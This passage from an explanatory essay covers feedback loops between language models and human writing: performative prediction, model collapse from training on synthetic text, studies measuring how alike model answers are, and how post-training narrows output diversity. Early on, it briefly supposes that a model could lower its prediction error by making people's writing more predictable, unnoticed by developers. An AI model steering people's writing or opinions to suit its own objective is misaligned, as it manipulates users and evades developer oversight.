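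One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how a stable model can be accurate and still have changed the outcome it predicts. A coin comes up heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and the chance of heads rises by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point the forecast is above 50%. A forecaster who predicts 70% will see heads 74% of the time. After retraining, the forecast is 74% and heads come up 74.8% of the time. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast is exactly right, but only because it has raised the chance of heads to 75%.

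A forecaster who took this influence into account could do even better on the usual measure of error. The best forecast is then about 83%, even though heads come up only 77% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Similarly, a language model could reduce its prediction errors by making people's writing more predictable. Developers do not train for this directly, but they might not notice if it happened. If each generation starts from the narrowed text, the process settles when everyone holds the same opinion, and a model's predictions would improve as the variety disappeared.

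A feedback loop can settle on a bad outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the worst available model.

### Training on model output

Research on model collapse studies a training loop with no people in it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on text from earlier models. According to the summary in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), errors accumulated first, and then rare events disappeared permanently. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalysed the team's ten-generation language-model runs, some of which kept 10% of the original text and others none. The models became much worse at predicting real text within one generation and then levelled off. The size of the decline depended on whether any original text remained.

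Rare things disappear even if nothing works against them. As Riis (2026) explains in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, a word that makes up a share *p* of the text will be missing from a generated batch of *M* words with probability

(1 − *p*)^*M*

A word that occurs once in a million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of a million. Its frequency stays the same on average, but if it drops to zero, a model that learns only from that batch cannot bring it back. In a batch of ten million words, the risk is less than one in 20,000, so single words are fairly safe in a real corpus. Unusual phrases and combinations of ideas are much rarer than single words, so they can still disappear.

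Shumailov's most severe runs discarded all the old text in each generation, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of stories as large as the first. Later models got steadily worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good as the first model or improved slightly when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

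Models also deteriorated, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a growing set of synthetic ones, so more text alone doesn't explain the difference. A simpler mathematical model shows why keeping the old data helps. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after 100 rounds is 100 times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much error as the first round, because each round's new text is a smaller share of the whole. The total error then never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's, however many rounds follow.

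Low error doesn't guarantee variety, though. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment with stories tests whether models can preserve an original corpus, whether or not people wrote it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that models trained on accumulated data can still do worse than models trained on real data alone.

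Moritz Hardt, who also worked on performative prediction, has since calculated how much new human text such a loop needs. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), each model learns from a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. Even a small share of human text, if written independently of the models, eventually brings their output close to human text. If the human share is 10% every time, the difference between the model and human text shrinks by 10% a round, and about a third of the original difference remains after ten rounds.

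Keeping all the old synthetic text makes this recovery much slower. If half of each new batch is human, reducing the difference to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. If only a tenth is human, it takes ten billion times as many. Accumulation therefore protects a corpus that starts out representative, but it also preserves the flaws of one that doesn't. These results assume unlimited data and perfect learning, so they leave out the chance losses that Riis describes.

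### Why an audience effect is different

Hardt's result depends on human text that no model has influenced. An audience effect changes that text, and his equations can be extended to show when this matters. If half of each training corpus is synthetic and a fifth of the human half copies the latest model, the share of text independent of models falls from 50% to 40%. The models then recover more slowly, but they still approach the way people originally wrote.

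If this fifth instead follows a fixed belief about what AI prefers, such as analysis over intuition, successive models converge on a mixture of four parts ordinary writing and one part adapted writing. Adding more human text does not help, because a fifth of that text follows the same belief. By this reasoning, a lasting misconception about machine readers could distort models more than people's imitation of models does.

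Collecting more text works well against the random loss of rare phrases, but not when writers all change their writing in the same way. An AI detector can't find that change either, because a person wrote every word.

In other ways, human writers are less at risk of losing diversity than a model that trains on itself. They learn things that no corpus contains, and they can abandon a belief about machine readers once it proves wrong, as the Etsy sellers may have done when their early changes brought no reward. Even people who adapt their style to an AI usually have something of their own to report, so their writing will probably lose variety in expression and opinion more than in facts. When people stop writing, the facts they would have reported are lost too.

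*Technohybridism* (2026) points out that machine-generated language can also change a community's habits without any retraining, as people select it and repeat it to each other. This social loop connects to the training loop when the resulting text enters a training corpus. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes the combination mathematically. In its account, a model's outputs change what users like, and users' preferences determine which outputs the next model learns from.

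There is little direct evidence of such a loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models, and presents them as the first real-world evidence that a loop between people and language models reinforces users' beliefs. But a new release can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. The drops also came too soon after the releases for a later model to have learned from the affected text. They could support the fifth link, from models to writers, but cannot show that the cycle continued.

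### How alike are models' answers?

If models already give very similar answers, they could pull many writers in the same direction. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same one, word for word.

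A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of unrelated answers, but any two answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison: pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs of answers scored above 0.8, under a setting meant to increase variety. A real effect therefore remains, but it is smaller than the first comparison suggested.

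Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing human baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 23 open models 390 prompts in 13 languages. About three volunteers had already answered each prompt. The three studies used the same embedding software, so their results are roughly comparable, although the prompts and languages differed.

| Answers compared | Similarity | Measured by |
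|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas from models | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

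Different models agreed with each other more than different people did in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, which the models handled less well. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers. Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check across different models, so the smaller gap between 0.75 and 0.66 is less certain.

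Human baselines may become harder to obtain. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from paid online workers, they suspected that language models had written most of them, and left them out.

A single similarity score also doesn't show what two answers share. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, length and the use of lists. The models mostly said similar things in different words. On the study's scale, 1 means two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are as different as random pairs. Overall meaning scored 0.905, but one measure of shared wording scored only 0.341, and formulaic openings and closings scored about 0.1.

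If a strong feedback loop were already running, models from different companies should be growing more alike, because they learn from much the same web. The evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied five families of open models and found that each model's answers became more repetitive between 2024 and 2026 on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed.

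The distance between models fell by 10% when measured by overall meaning but rose by 9.6% when measured sentence by sentence. The sentence-level measure agreed better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing, although the researchers tested this on only 90 pairs. The newer models also differed from the older ones in size and design, so the trend doesn't isolate the web's effect. Still, these results give little support to the idea that all models are rapidly converging.

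### Post-training or the corpus?

Much of the sameness in a model's answers appears after pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the intermediate versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that its developers released. Each version answered each prompt 16 times, across 15 kinds of task, including stories, summaries and mathematics. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning remained after each stage of training.

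| Version | After supervised finetuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two steps | | | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate example answers. Only two other models had written those answers, and Karouzos and colleagues think this is why it narrowed so sharply. The Instruct version's examples came from more sources, and it kept more variety until preference tuning. Preference tuning also seems to make different models more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with another open model, Tülu 3, and found that the distance in meaning between them fell from 0.252 before preference tuning to 0.172 after it.

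Losing variety is not always bad. In some programming tasks, most of the lost variety was wrong answers. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but its first answers to a set of school mathematics problems were right at most 61% of the time, compared with 93% for Think. The loss is harder to defend in creative writing or on questions of value, where several answers can be good.

These percentages don't measure how much sameness the corpus causes, because they take the base model as 100%, and a base model might already be less varied than the people it learned from. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences that pretraining has already created. They asked base models to complete metaphors. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy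 to help", as a chatbot's answer might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river.

The study also tried to teach the base model new metaphors through finetuning. A single example of the image the model already used most made that image much more common in its output, while a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect. The model began using the sandwich comparison only after training on five to seven copies. An image's frequency in the pretraining corpus did not by itself predict which image a model would use most. The study covers only five metaphor topics and small models.

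The two studies are compatible if a base model learns one most likely answer and many less likely ones, and post-training makes the most likely answer dominate. Changes in public writing would then have their largest effect when they change which answer is most likely. If two opinions were almost equally common in a corpus, a small audience effect could make the slightly rarer one more common, and post-training could then make it the model's usual answer. Nobody has tested this with opinions. At present, though, developers' choices in post-training probably affect the overall variety of a model's answers more than any change in how the public writes.

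### What could interrupt the loop?

The decline of "delve" suggests that some writers deliberately move away from what they take to be AI style. In the calculation above, 30% of writers moving halfway towards the average reduced the variance to 0.775. If another 10% moved to 1.5 times their original distance from the average, the variance would be 0.90. A fairly small group of contrarians can therefore restore much of the spread, though less if they all adopt the same alternative style.

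Disagreement among AI judges could also preserve variety. If everyone moves halfway towards one ideal, the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, but if half of them move halfway towards 1 and the other half move halfway towards −1, it falls only to 0.5.

Current AI judges may not disagree with one another enough to have this effect. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models' ratings of emotions had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another and 0.47 with people's ratings. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of many answers and found that AI judges matched the human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even among answers of similar overall quality. A writer with unusual taste might therefore please some human readers but get similarly lukewarm ratings from every AI judge, whichever company made it.

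Developers can train models for variety. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking example answers from more sources, and list training methods that reward a model for keeping several good answers instead of concentrating on one. They expect broader data to slow the loss of variety, but think preventing it will require changing the training method. Most companies, however, have a commercial reason to put quality ahead of variety, and a user who asks a question only once doesn't see how similar the model's other answers would have been.

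Better prompts are an easier way to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, then repeated the request with different instructions, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one embedding measure, this more than tripled the variety of the pooled answers. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. Yet the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Prompts can evidently make models use the most common idea less often, but they may do less to produce new ideas.

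Publishers and platforms also affect the loop when they choose which texts people see. In Riis's mathematical model, if publication merely repeats what is already common, public text becomes so shallow that a simple program looking at a few words at a time could reproduce its patterns. Rules that reward correctness, quality or novelty can preserve deeper structure indefinitely, but preserving structure doesn't necessarily preserve variety. When Riis ran a small version of the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter that favoured text the program could keep continuing made the results more repetitive. Editors and designers of ranking systems who want variety would have to select for it directly, using a measure that counts ideas as well as words.
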